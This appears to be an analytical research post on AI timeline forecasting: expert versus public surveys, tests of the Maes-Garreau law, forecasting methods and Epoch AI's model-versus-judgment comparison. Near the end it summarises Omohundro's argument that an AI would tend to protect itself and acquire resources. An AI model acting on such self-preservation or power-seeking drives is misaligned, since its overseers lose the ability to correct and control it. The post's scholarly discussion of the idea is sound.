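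The group averages were close. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the public 41% and superforecasters 45%. Among economists, the middle half of the answers ran from 17% to 60%, so being an economist is a very weak predictor of how fast someone expects AI to advance.

The public also gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists did, 18% compared with 14%. In the panel, experts expected faster progress than the public, but the two results are compatible. Most of the experts in the Chicago sample were economists, whom Karger and colleagues chose mainly for their knowledge of the economy, and the scenarios described broad capabilities rather than test scores or working hours. Both studies define their groups properly, but whether experts expect faster progress than the public still depends on which experts are surveyed and what they are asked.

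This is clearer in the forecasts of US economic growth. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth, with the AI industry and policy groups combined as "AI experts".

| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 4.5% |

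AI experts, economists and the public gave Karger and colleagues similar forecasts for the next few years, but they disagreed a good deal about the 2040s if AI advances rapidly. The public's forecasts for the 2040s (second column) are closer to the AI experts' than the economists' are. We don't yet know which group is most accurate.

A well-defined group of experts may still be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and received completed surveys from 147, about 3%, some of whom they later excluded. The survey took eight hours on average, so those who finished it were probably unusually interested in the subject. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for experience and region made little difference to the main results. The sample included only 52 AI experts, too few for a similar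 correction, so their figures describe the sample better than the profession.

### What similar forecasts show about skill

Armstrong and Sotala inferred from similar graphs of expert and non-expert predictions that experts added nothing. AI Impacts notes that even a real similarity would be only weak evidence for this, because laypeople may get their information from experts. For example, the journalist Darrach reported Minsky's estimate, so both gave the same date. Comparing their predictions would make Minsky's knowledge look worthless because Darrach had relied on it.

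People can also agree because they saw the same figures. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently beside their questions, and suggest that respondents' forecasts may have stayed too close to it. Economists and laypeople who start from the same recent growth rate and adjust it slightly will give similar answers, even if their knowledge differs.

Armstrong and Sotala's graphs were also limited because they showed waiting times rather than dates. If one group predicted in 1970 that AI was twenty years away, and another predicted the same in 2010, their histograms would be identical. But if AI arrived in 2030, the first group would be wrong by forty years and the second exactly right. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that experts could be more accurate despite the similar graphs, although they took the similarity as a strong hint that both groups were reasoning in the same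 way.

If two groups predict the same event at the same time and their dates have the same distribution, their average error must be the same, so they are equally accurate on that prediction. The experts might still do better on other questions, or be better at explaining what would change their minds.

A difference between groups is also hard to interpret. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more or because optimists are more likely to enter the field, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap. Measuring skill requires comparing the forecasts with what happened.

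In such a comparison, anyone who expects fast progress on every question can still look knowledgeable in a period when progress is fast. A fairer test would include questions on which AI advanced slowly, such as the adoption of a technology that turned out to be unpopular, and forecasters would be scored on how well they told the two kinds of question apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared forecasts with outcomes for a project that preceded the panel. The project was a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the specialists performed equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Unlike the 2012 comparison, this one measured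 accuracy. But superforecasters are some of the best forecasters available, so the result does not show that specialist knowledge is useless or that an ordinary member of the public would have done as well.

The result also doesn't show who will be right about human-level AI, because the questions covered only about three years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers say they will use questions about 2030 to study how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over five to eight. Even eight years is much shorter than most of the predicted waits in the historical datasets.

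## Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Forecasters who hope that AI will save them from dying might persuade themselves that it will arrive within their lifetimes. Kevin Kelly formulated this suspicion as the Maes-Garreau law. The name is used for two different claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the other.

In his post on The Technium, Kelly himself wrote the lifetime version of the claim, that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in ten years fits this version, and so does one who expects it in 45 years.

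Kelly also made a narrower claim in the same post, that the dates Pattie Maes's colleagues gave for the Singularity seemed to cluster just before the years in which they would probably die. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in ten years is a counterexample to this claim, because the predicted date falls long before they are likely to die.

Later researchers mostly tested the clustering version of the law. Armstrong and Sotala considered someone a perfect example of the law if they expected AI at the exact end of their life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* begins with the clustering version and then quotes Kelly's definition as a clarification, although the two imply different predictions.

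### Maes's talk and Kelly's chart

The most striking evidence comes from Maes's 1993 talk, and nobody can check it. Rodney Brooks attended the talk and knew Maes well because she had been his postdoctoral researcher, according to the longer extract from his book in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). He recalled that everyone on her list expected that they could copy their mind into a computer at about the age of seventy. Brooks did not say how many people she had found or how closely the years matched. The pattern would be remarkable if ten people all came within two years of their seventieth birthdays, but not if three people came within ten years.

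Even a close match between predicted dates and forecasters' life expectancies might not show that hope had influenced the predictions. Many of those who predicted mind uploading were interested in it as a way to live forever, and someone who expected it in 2300 would have had little personal reason to talk about it. People may therefore have become enthusiasts because they already expected uploading within their lifetimes.

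Kelly's own chart gives weaker support for his law, which is about "most" predictions. It shows the predicted Singularity coming before the predictor's death in only half of the cases, even though it generously assumes that everyone lives to 100. Kelly also acknowledged that he had not looked at many predictions about other technologies.

In an online discussion of the post, one critic compared the chart with what the people on it had said and called the data "just terrible quality". The chart gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability across the whole twenty-first century and beyond. It gave 2005 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was the low end of a range he had since disowned. Both years had already passed when Kelly published the chart in 2007.

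The chart used 2045 for Ray Kurzweil, which is his date for the Singularity. The critic pointed out that Kurzweil expected brain emulation and life extension, the technologies that would keep him alive, in the decade before that. The chart gave 2070 for Marvin Minsky, who, according to the critic, had also said "5 to 500" years. John McCarthy is on record with the same phrase, so the critic may have confused the two men. Kelly also missed people who avoided the word "Singularity", including several well-known scientists who expected superintelligent AI only long after their own deaths.

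Some of these errors hardly affect the lifetime version. Yudkowsky gave an early range of 2005 to 2020, and he would have been about forty in 2020. Moving Kurzweil's date earlier also keeps it within his lifetime. But errors of ten or fifteen years make the chart useless for testing the clustering version, which depends on how close each date is to the predictor's death.

The critic suggested selecting living forecasters for some reason other than their interest in the Singularity, such as attendance at an AI conference, and asking them for a range or a full set of probabilities. Later surveys of AI researchers came close to this design.

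### Sotala's 37 differences

Sotala used the original dataset to run a better test than Kelly's chart and posted it in the comments under *AI timeline predictions*. He assumed that everyone would die at eighty, or at their current age if they were already older, and subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted date of AI. A result of −20 means that the person predicted AI twenty years before their own expected death. He kept only each person's earliest prediction. The table groups his 37 results, and its three middle rows each cover eleven years.

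| Predicted arrival of AI | Predictions |
|---|---|
| 17 or more years before expected death | 8 |
| 6 to 16 years before | 7 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 16 years after | 4 |
| 17 or more years after | 12 |

Only six of the 37 forecasters (16%) gave a date for AI within five years of their expected death. The difference between the two dates is negative for sixteen forecasters, zero for two and positive for nineteen, with a median of +2 years.

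The median would be close to zero even if nobody had thought about their own death, so it is weak support for the clustering version. Under Sotala's rule a fifty-year-old has thirty years left, which is also the median wait in AI Impacts' edited dataset. The two numbers therefore roughly cancel when a group of mostly middle-aged people make typical predictions. Clustering concerns how far the individual results lie from zero. The middle half of them run from −10 to +30 years, and the extremes are −41 and +184.

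Under the clustering version of the law, predicted dates should cluster just before the forecaster's death, but a window of five years either way also counts dates just after it. Nine of the 37 predictions fall in the ten years up to and including the forecaster's expected year of death, and five fall in the ten years after. This imbalance is consistent with the law, but if each of those fourteen predictions were equally likely to fall in either period, at least nine would fall in the earlier one about 21% of the time.

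### Why the published counts differ

Sotala and Armstrong published several other counts, which seem to disagree.

| Predictions included | Number | Within the lifetime | Within 5 years of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that Sotala could classify | 65 | 31 (48%) | not given |
| Earliest per person | 46 | 19 (41%) | not given |
| Earliest per person, with a calculated difference | 37 | 18 (49%) | 6 (16%) |
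| 2012 paper | 55 | not given | 12 (22%) |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from people whose ages Sotala did not have. He included them in his first two counts if their predicted dates were so late that they would obviously be dead by then. He could not calculate an exact difference for them, which would explain why the number of people fell from 46 to 37. The missing ages would also explain why the paper has 55 predictions rather than 65, if it kept repeated predictions by the same person but left out predictions by people of unknown age.

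Including these people biases the first two counts against the lifetime version, because a forecaster of unknown age counted as a miss if they predicted AI in 200 years but was left out if they predicted it in ten. If the ten predictions missing from the paper are all of this kind, 31 of the remaining 55 (56%) fall within the predictor's lifetime. That is a majority, as Kelly's law requires, but it counts some people more than once. With one prediction per person, the share is about half.

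Repeated predictions may also explain why the paper found more dates close to death. If its 55 predictions consist of the 37 in Sotala's list and 18 further ones by the same people, six of those 18 were within five years of the predictor's expected death. For example, I. J. Good, born in 1916, would have reached the expected age of death, eighty, in 1996. His 1962 guess of 1978 was eighteen years before that, but his 1970 estimate of 1994 was only two years before. He died in 2009, so the date counted as close to his death came fifteen years before it.

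The assumed lifespan matters for everyone else too. Maes used 70 years, Sotala 80 and Kelly 100. Raising it by ten years lowers all of Sotala's differences by about ten years, so we can estimate how his results would change. These estimates are approximate because people already older than the assumed lifespan need a special rule.

| Assumed age at death | Within the lifetime | Within 5 years of death |
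|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11 of 37 (30%) | 8 (22%) |
| 80 | 18 of 37 (49%) | 6 (16%) |
| 90 | 23 of 37 (62%) | 3 (8%) |
| 100 | 27 of 37 (73%) | 3 (8%) |

The lifetime version therefore fails if people expect to live to 70 and does well if they expect to live to 100. Some futurists in the dataset hoped that medicine would greatly extend their lives, so the higher ages may better match their expectations. The clustering version does poorly at every age in the table, and worst at the ages those futurists would have chosen.

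### How many matches would chance produce?

To interpret these percentages, we need to know what they would be if forecasters ignored their age. Suppose everyone says AI is 25 years away, and their ages are spread evenly from 30 to 80. If we count a lifetime as 80 years, everyone under 55 would expect AI within their lifetime. That is half of the forecasters, about the same share as in the real data, even though no one in the example took their age into account.

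A reader of Armstrong's post suggested the right comparison, which is to pair ages and predictions at random. Suppose three forecasters aged 30, 50 and 70 say that AI is 50, 30 and 10 years away, so each expects it at age 80. There are six ways to assign the three predictions to the three forecasters. In one, all three expect AI at 80; in three, only one forecaster does; and in two, none do. Chance alone would therefore make all three expect AI at 80 one time in six, and one forecaster on average.

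With the real data, an analyst would shuffle the 37 waiting times among the 37 ages thousands of times and count the dates within five years of death after each shuffle. Six such dates would be good evidence of clustering if only 1% of the shuffles produced six or more, but no evidence if half of them did. Sotala looked at his list of differences and replied that the result seemed roughly what chance would produce.

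We can roughly check that judgment against the neighbouring rows in the table of differences. The eleven-year ranges on either side of the middle one contain seven and four predictions, an average of 5.5. We would expect about that many in the middle range if the differences were spread smoothly, and it contains six.

A small group of forecasters could still be choosing dates near their own deaths. With only 37 people, the 95% interval for the 16% share runs from about 8% to 31%. If chance accounts for 15%, up to a fifth of forecasters could be choosing dates this way without this test detecting it.

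### What a correlation of −0.017 rules out

AI Impacts calculated the correlation between forecasters' ages and their predicted time to AI, and found it was −0.017 in the edited dataset. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned eighty, the predicted time would fall by one year for each year of age, and the correlation would be −1.

The 95% interval for that figure depends on how many of the 65 entries had ages, which AI Impacts does not state. It runs from about −0.33 to 0.30 if 40 did, and from about −0.26 to 0.23 if all 65 did. In both cases, the data rule out a strict law in which everyone predicts AI will arrive in the year of their death.

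They do not rule out a looser law, because the correlation also depends on how much forecasts vary for other reasons. The correlation equals the change in the wait per year of age, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ages and divided by the standard deviation of the waits. If the standard deviation were 12 years for ages and 40 years for waits, and the average wait fell by a year for each year of age, the correlation would be only −0.3. A standard deviation of 40 years for waits is plausible, given that the figure for Sotala's differences is about 45. A correlation of −0.3 is inside the interval for 40 people and slightly outside the interval for 65.

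If half of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive in the year of their death and the rest ignored their age, the correlation between age and prediction would be about −0.15. A study would need about 350 forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

AI Impacts describes the correlation as evidence against a bias towards predicting AI within one's lifetime, but it is much better evidence against the clustering version. Under the lifetime version, only people old enough to have few years left need to give shorter waits. If everybody under sixty predicted AI in about fifteen years, with small random differences, they would all expect to live to see it, yet the correlation between age and waiting time would be roughly zero.

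Another chart by Sotala showed that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes. We should expect this if age has no effect on forecasts. If a thirty-year-old and a seventy-year-old both predict AI in 25 years, they would be 55 and 95 when it arrived. Armstrong thought that fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely than others to place AI just within their lifetimes, but considered the effect very weak. It too could arise because forecasts of about twenty years are popular.

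### Tests on later surveys

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to invite and ask everyone the same questions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They tested whether seniority predicted how soon respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They measured seniority as years since starting a PhD, which is a reasonable substitute for age.

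If forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, more senior people should expect noticeably shorter waits. A 35-year-old has 45 years left before turning 80 and a 45-year-old has 35, which is 22% less. But in a regression that also included gender, citations, region and question wording, waits were about 10% longer for each standard deviation of seniority, with a 95% interval from 15% shorter to 42% longer. If a standard deviation of seniority is ten years, the interval excludes the expected 22% reduction. If it is six years, the expected reduction is only 13%, which the interval does not exclude. The sample was probably quite young, since the median respondent had been in the field for six years, and that makes any effect of age harder to detect.

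In the same survey, the average forecast seems to fit the law, but the forecasts of regional groups do not. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years, when a 33-year-old researcher would be 78, near the end of a typical lifespan. But respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected to wait 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected to wait 74. A 33-year-old would then be 63 by the Asian group's forecast and 107 by the North American group's. For both groups to be predicting the ends of their own lives, the Asian group would have to be about 44 years older.

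Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, resurveyed the same respondents in 2019 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. This design is useful for testing the law because people get older while their expected year of death stays about the same. Under the clustering version, each person's predicted date should stay the same and the wait should shrink by three years. Instead, the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, and the wait grew from 46 years to 57. The change was not statistically significant, so the panel was too small to rule out a constant date.

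### Mind uploading and wishful thinking

AI Impacts suggests that the law may hold for some technologies but not for human-level AI. If people choose dates because they want to escape death, the effect should be strongest for inventions that would save them directly, such as mind uploading, and weaker for a machine that can only do a typical person's job. Maes could have been right about her colleagues even though Armstrong and Sotala found no similar pattern in a collection of AI predictions.

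According to Kelly, the people who interested him and Maes thought that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately, so they expected AI to save them from death almost as soon as it arrived. Futurists with similar hopes made many of the predictions in the dataset. Kelly's law covers only favourable predictions, but other forecasters in the dataset feared what AI would do. A fair test would separate the hopeful forecasters from the fearful ones, which would leave very few people in each group.

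Kelly also offered an explanation that does not involve hope. He argued that people find it hard to imagine the world after their death, so they place the future they can picture within their own lives. If this is the cause, the law should apply to human-level AI as much as to uploading, and also to technologies that nobody wants. The lack of clustering in the AI data is therefore stronger evidence against this explanation than against the idea that people hope to be rescued.

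As further support, Kelly noted that forecasters expected several large changes around 2040, when most baby boomers would be dead. His examples included China's economy overtaking that of the United States and world population peaking. People of one generation have similar birth years, so a shared preference for 2040 looks the same as a preference for the end of one's life. Comparing forecasters of different ages can separate the two. If a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old both predicted 2040 in 2007, they would be 93 and 63 by then, so their lifespans could not explain the agreement.

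AI Impacts takes the law's failure as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI predictions. This is reasonable for wishful thinking tied to a person's own death, but these tests would not detect other kinds. If everyone's hopes made their forecasts ten years too early, the dates would be badly biased, but their correlation with age would not change. People might want AI soon to cure a relative, become rich or see their research succeed, and none of those wishes is tied to their own life expectancy.

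Hope alone may not lead people to predict that AI will arrive just before they die, since someone who wanted to be saved would feel safer with AI arriving in five years. For predictions to cluster just before death, people would also need a reason to predict later dates, such as knowing that nobody yet knows how to build the machine. They would then settle on the latest date that still helps them.

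AI Impacts proposes the more general test of whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. Grace and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both asked about the timing of advanced AI and its effects on humanity, so their surveys could be used for this test. A correlation would still be hard to interpret. People may expect AI soon because they want it, but a researcher who has seen rapid progress might come to think both that AI is close and that its problems are solvable. Wishful thinking could also be harder to detect if people who think AI is both dangerous and close are especially likely to answer.

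## Does the method behind a prediction change the date?

In the original dataset, predictions based on an expert's unexplained judgment look much like all the others. Armstrong and Sotala had sorted the predictions by method to learn which kinds deserve more trust, and they had good reasons to expect unaided judgment to do badly. They found the similarity by accident, because they mistook the expert authority column for a list of experts. Forecasters have since begun to publish their models and their personal opinions separately, and the dates from the two can differ by decades.

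### Six methods and two leftovers

Epoch AI's 2023 review of AI timelines describes a causal model of when whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running the scan on a computer) will arrive. The modeller estimated when there would be enough computing power, a project able to pay for it, good enough scanners and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. In the model, emulation arrives once all four are in place, and the median date is 2064.

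Hans Moravec and David Waltz used non-causal models, which only extend a trend. They projected the growth of computing power until it reached an estimate of the human brain's.

Robin Hanson took the outside view. He treated the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and used their timing to predict the next one, which he argued AI or brain emulation would cause. A later model that builds on this work gives an 8% chance that by 2050 there will be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

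Philosophical arguments often conclude that AI is impossible. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's theorem, and that computers could not translate languages because translation requires intuition. Muehlhauser found Taube's book unpersuasive and stopped reading after four chapters. Taube apparently never explained why a machine could not be intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem if the human brain can.

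The last two methods rely on somebody's judgment. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed 1978, introducing the date with the words "for what it is worth" and giving no calculation. Armstrong's own prediction of 2207 is an example of non-expert authority, since it rested on a feeling and Armstrong counted it as a non-expert's in *AI timeline prediction data*. Armstrong and Sotala applied the same label to experts making predictions outside their own field. They expected chief executives, historians and physicists to be no more accurate about AI than anyone else.

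The spreadsheet's two further codes are "restatement", presumably for entries that repeat an earlier prediction, and "unclear".

Many predictions mix several methods. Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos" uses the outside view to group biological evolution, technology and computing together. It then explains their common pace with a causal model, and uses Moore's law, a non-causal model, as a key input. According to Armstrong and Sotala, the main evidence for Kurzweil's law is his own expertise. Classifying this prediction under one method would leave out most of how Kurzweil arrived at it.

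### What the accidental comparison found

Similar shares of the predictions with and without the expert authority code put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Excluding dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues also reported a similar spread, with a standard deviation of 26 years for predictions with the code and 27 years for those without it.

If good arguments had led people towards the same answer, the predictions without the code should have been closer together. But only 88 predictions remain after removing the late ones, and even if all were independent, the true standard deviations could differ by seven to nine years in either direction.

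The code also poorly separates people who had reasons from people who did not. Grace points out that several people in the dataset gave reasons only about half the time. Kurzweil, for example, might mention the growth of computing power in one interview and leave it out of the next without changing his date. The code would then record how much he explained each time, although his method was the same.

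The 33 predictions without the code are also a mixture, and differences within a mixture can cancel out. Suppose half came from trend models that put AI 15 years ahead on average, and half from non-experts who put it 35 years ahead. Their overall average would be 25 years, the same as for a group of experts who all said 25, even though the method made a 20-year difference.

AI Impacts notes that both public versions of the dataset include the method codes, so a researcher could compare the methods one by one. But if each of the 33 predictions had one of the seven remaining codes, there would be fewer than five predictions per code on average. Only a very large difference would be visible in samples that small.

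### Why Armstrong and Sotala distrusted judgment

Armstrong and Sotala's doubts about expert judgment came mainly from psychology. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed features of a task that help or hinder experts, and argued that the task matters more than who the expert is. The first two columns below paraphrase his list, and the third applies it to predicting human-level AI.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Predicting human-level AI |
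|---|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | it keeps changing | keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour | unclear |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree | they disagree |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable | less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors | people expect errors |
| the task repeats | it is unique | unique |
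| they get feedback | they get none | almost none |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is | mostly subjective |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot | possible, but many don't |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare | rare in 2012 |

Armstrong and Sotala thought that only one feature, that people expect and allow errors, clearly favoured the forecasters. They considered feedback one of the most important features. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the result the next day, and can check hundreds of forecasts a year. Somebody who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2020 had to wait thirty years for a single result, which taught them little about how to make the next prediction.

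Forecasters can improve some of these conditions. They can divide the problem into parts, practise on related questions that resolve sooner, or publish interim predictions. They can also write down their criteria and apply them with a simple formula, which often gives better results than asking the same experts directly. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many people in the dataset had done none of this.

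### Accumulated work and new insight

Whether a model deserves more trust than a guess also depends on what kind of progress AI still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", meaning progress that comes from enough money and hard work, from "insight", which needs unexpected new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Managers can estimate how long a project will take if they are not directly involved, and the release dates studios announce for video games are often optimistic but seldom absurd. Moore's law is an extreme case of predictable grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady trend.

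The timing of an insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unsolved in 2012. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close, but thought any prediction of the date would need much wider margins than a prediction about grind.

Laplace's rule gives a wide range of possible waits. In 2012, after 153 years without a proof, it would have given a median wait of another 154 years, with a one in four chance of a proof within about 50 years and a one in four chance of waiting more than about 460. The difference between grind and insight is a matter of degree, as Armstrong and colleagues later wrote. Grind produces more computing power, which can bring insights sooner if computers can search for new ideas.

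Many predictions in the dataset assume that AI will arrive once computers reach some level of performance, such as the number of operations the brain performs per second. Armstrong and Sotala accepted such arguments only if the predictor also showed that no new insight was necessary, which they found predictors often didn't do. They thought whole brain emulation was one of the few approaches for which someone had made that case convincingly.

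The wait for AI depends heavily on how many insights are involved and whether any one of them would be enough. Suppose researchers have a 1% chance each year of finding any particular insight. If AI needs one specific insight, the median wait is 69 years. If any one of five would be enough, the median wait falls to 14 years, but if AI needs all five, the median wait rises to about 200 years.

One model in Epoch AI's review is an attempt to forecast insight. It combines a count of major AI discoveries since 1945 with a guess at the fraction already made, and assumes that new ones will continue at a steady rate. Its median date is after 3000. That could be too early, because the remaining discoveries may be harder to make, or too late, because investment in research is growing.

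### A test for trend models

Unlike causal models, trend models don't propose causes that a critic can dispute, so Armstrong and Sotala proposed a counterfactual test for them. The tester imagines a slightly different history, changing only things the model ignores, and checks whether the model would still have worked. If a plausible change would have made the model fail, it either conflicts with what we believe about history or has a hidden assumption.

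Hanson's series of revolutions did badly because its predicted date for the next revolution depends on the intervals between past ones, which could have been different. A different climate could have confined early humans to a few regions and delayed farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked large coal reserves and industrialised later. Each change would alter the predicted date without obviously making AI easier or harder to build.

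Kurzweil's broader law failed for similar reasons, since a meteor impact could have delayed evolution by millions of years. Moore's law did much better. Chipmakers have kept it going through several changes of technology, and Armstrong and Sotala found little that could have stopped it except a major catastrophe or the end of the market economy.

The test's verdicts depend on how freely the tester invents alternative histories. An asteroid strike in 1985 would have ended Moore's law, but Armstrong and Sotala thought it reasonable to assume no such disasters. They did not allow the same assumption for Kurzweil's law because it covers the whole history of life, which includes such disasters. They presented the test as a way to find where people disagree and did not claim it could rule out a model.

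Even a trend that passes the test isn't enough to forecast AI. The forecaster still has to estimate how much computing power AI requires, usually by judgment. If computing power doubles every two years, estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand give dates about twenty years apart.

### Five famous predictions

In the 2014 paper, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh applied these tools to five well-known works. They concluded that every predictor was overconfident and that models gave better predictions than expert intuition alone.

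| Work | Methods | Armstrong and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Expert judgment, outside view | Reasonable at the time, but very wrong |
| Dreyfus, *Alchemy and AI*, 1965 | Outside view, non-expert judgment, philosophical argument | Mostly right, but too extreme |
| Searle's Chinese Room, 1980 | Philosophical argument, expert judgment | Few direct predictions, but some can be extracted |
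| Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | Expert judgment, causal and non-causal models, some philosophical argument | Impressive predictions, poor self-assessment |
| Omohundro's paper on AI drives, 2008 | Philosophical argument, expert judgment | Good as a warning, unproven as a forecast |

The Dartmouth organisers proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The organisers were among the leading experts of the time, and had often succeeded by turning a complicated problem into a simple model. Computers already did difficult mathematics, so nobody had much reason to think understanding English would be harder. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that machines still could not fully do any of the tasks in the proposal. Machines took more than sixty years to use language fluently.

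Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, because the field kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. He also saw that ambiguity and context would cause computers great trouble. But his conclusion that digital computers could not be used to work directly towards intelligent machines was much too strong.

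John Searle's Chinese room argument put no limit on what machines could do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions behind it. They judged two correct, including the prediction that the symbol-based AI of the period would fail. They thought it was too early to judge the third, that a project using brain-like components would succeed sooner than one using standard programming. Today's leading systems run on ordinary digital hardware, which counts against this third prediction, though their neural networks are loosely based on the brain.

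Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine built only to play chess would tend to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because doing so would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that an AI could develop such drives, but thought the claim that it very probably would needed further assumptions. Many people, for example, show little interest in improving themselves or gaining power, so intelligent beings do not always have these drives.

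Only Kurzweil's book has a numerical score for the accuracy of its predictions. Armstrong and colleagues divided its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged in random order. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. In 531 assessments, the volunteers rated predictions true or weakly true 42% of the time and false or weakly false 46% of the time, and could not classify the rest. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned gave much higher scores, 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

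Armstrong and colleagues saw Kurzweil's results as support for extending trends in computing. They took his generous self-assessment as a sign that he made poor use of feedback, so they recommended trusting his model more than his judgment. But the volunteers did not score the two separately. A trend in computing power can't by itself predict how people will use computers, so many of the 172 statements must have depended on both.

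The five cases are weak evidence that models beat judgment. Only Kurzweil used causal or trend models. Dreyfus, an outsider, made an argument that did better than the Dartmouth experts' plan, but neither relied on such a model. Armstrong and colleagues cite stronger evidence from research on other subjects, where simple formulas often outperformed experts. Researchers in those fields could compare many predictions with known outcomes, which nobody can yet do for human-level AI.

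### Famous predictions are not typical ones

People remember experts who were badly wrong and outsiders who were surprisingly right. If the Dartmouth proposal had been cautious, or Dreyfus had been mistaken, fewer people would discuss them today, and a paper about famous predictions might not have included them.

This kind of selection can be very misleading. Suppose that 100 outsiders criticised AI in the 1960s and ten were largely right. If people still remember half of those who were right but only one in twenty of those who were wrong, they remember about five of each. Outsiders would then seem to have been right half of the time, when only 10% were. Taube, another outsider who attacked AI in the 1960s, is much less famous than Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues partly recognised this danger, as they warned that most predictions by outsiders are wrong.

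Some experts of the period were less confident than the famous examples suggest. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an estimate that AI would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He expected a partnership between people and computers, once developed, to last about 15 years, but added that it might last 10 or 500. Few people quote this as an early AI forecast, probably because it was neither bold nor clearly wrong.

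The verdict on Dreyfus could be correct despite selection. Muehlhauser read the 1965 report independently, expecting to dislike it, and found its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But he knew what had happened in the next fifty years, and could not be sure the report would have persuaded him in 1965. Kurzweil's score is less vulnerable to selection because the volunteers' list covered the book's predictions for 2009, including the forgettable ones. The book was famous, however, and that may be why it was chosen.

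A fairer test would start with a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known. Researchers could draw a random sample from it, hide the forecasters' names, and have one group classify the methods and another judge the accuracy.

### Models and judgment since 2020

Epoch AI's review allows a more direct comparison than the historical dataset because it separates forecasts based on explicit models from those based on judgment. Some of the models use the "inside view", which draws on details of the technology such as the cost of computing, and others use the "outside view". The forecasts concern slightly different kinds of transformative or general AI.

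| Forecast | Kind | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside-view model | 47% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside-view model | 25% | 2064 |
| Open Philanthropy's method based on years of failure | Outside-view model | 11% | after 2100 |
| Revolutions in growth, after Hanson | Outside-view model | 8% | after 2100 |
| Rate of insights | Outside-view model | 8% | after 3000 |
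| Metaculus, October 2022 | Judgment | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, personal forecast | Judgment | 60% | 2040 |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 60% | 2043 |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | Judgment | 40% | 2059 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Judgment | 44% | 2060 |

Epoch AI's staff weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted each. The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments, a difference of 44 years. They averaged probabilities for the models but odds for the judgments, which could have exaggerated the gap, though apparently not by much. Averaging odds for both lowers the models' chance by 2050 from the published 27% to about 24% and leaves the judgments' at 57%.

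Most of the gap between models and human judgments comes from the outside-view models. The biological anchors model has a median of 2052, well within the range of the judgments. Models that extend current inputs to AI research give dates this century, whereas outside-view models leave a large chance that AI needs unforeseen breakthroughs and takes centuries. The date therefore depends more on which of these two kinds of model is used than on whether a model or a person makes the prediction.

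Judgments and models also influence each other. Cotra built the biological anchors model, then changed some of its assumptions and gave a personal forecast twelve years earlier than the model's median. The model itself depends heavily on judgment, because Cotra had to decide how much weight to give each of several biological comparisons. These compare the computation needed to train an AI with quantities ranging from one human lifetime to the whole of evolution, and the estimates run from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>52</sup> operations. That range spans 93 doublings, so even if the amount of computation developers could afford doubled every year, they would reach the highest estimate 93 years after the lowest.

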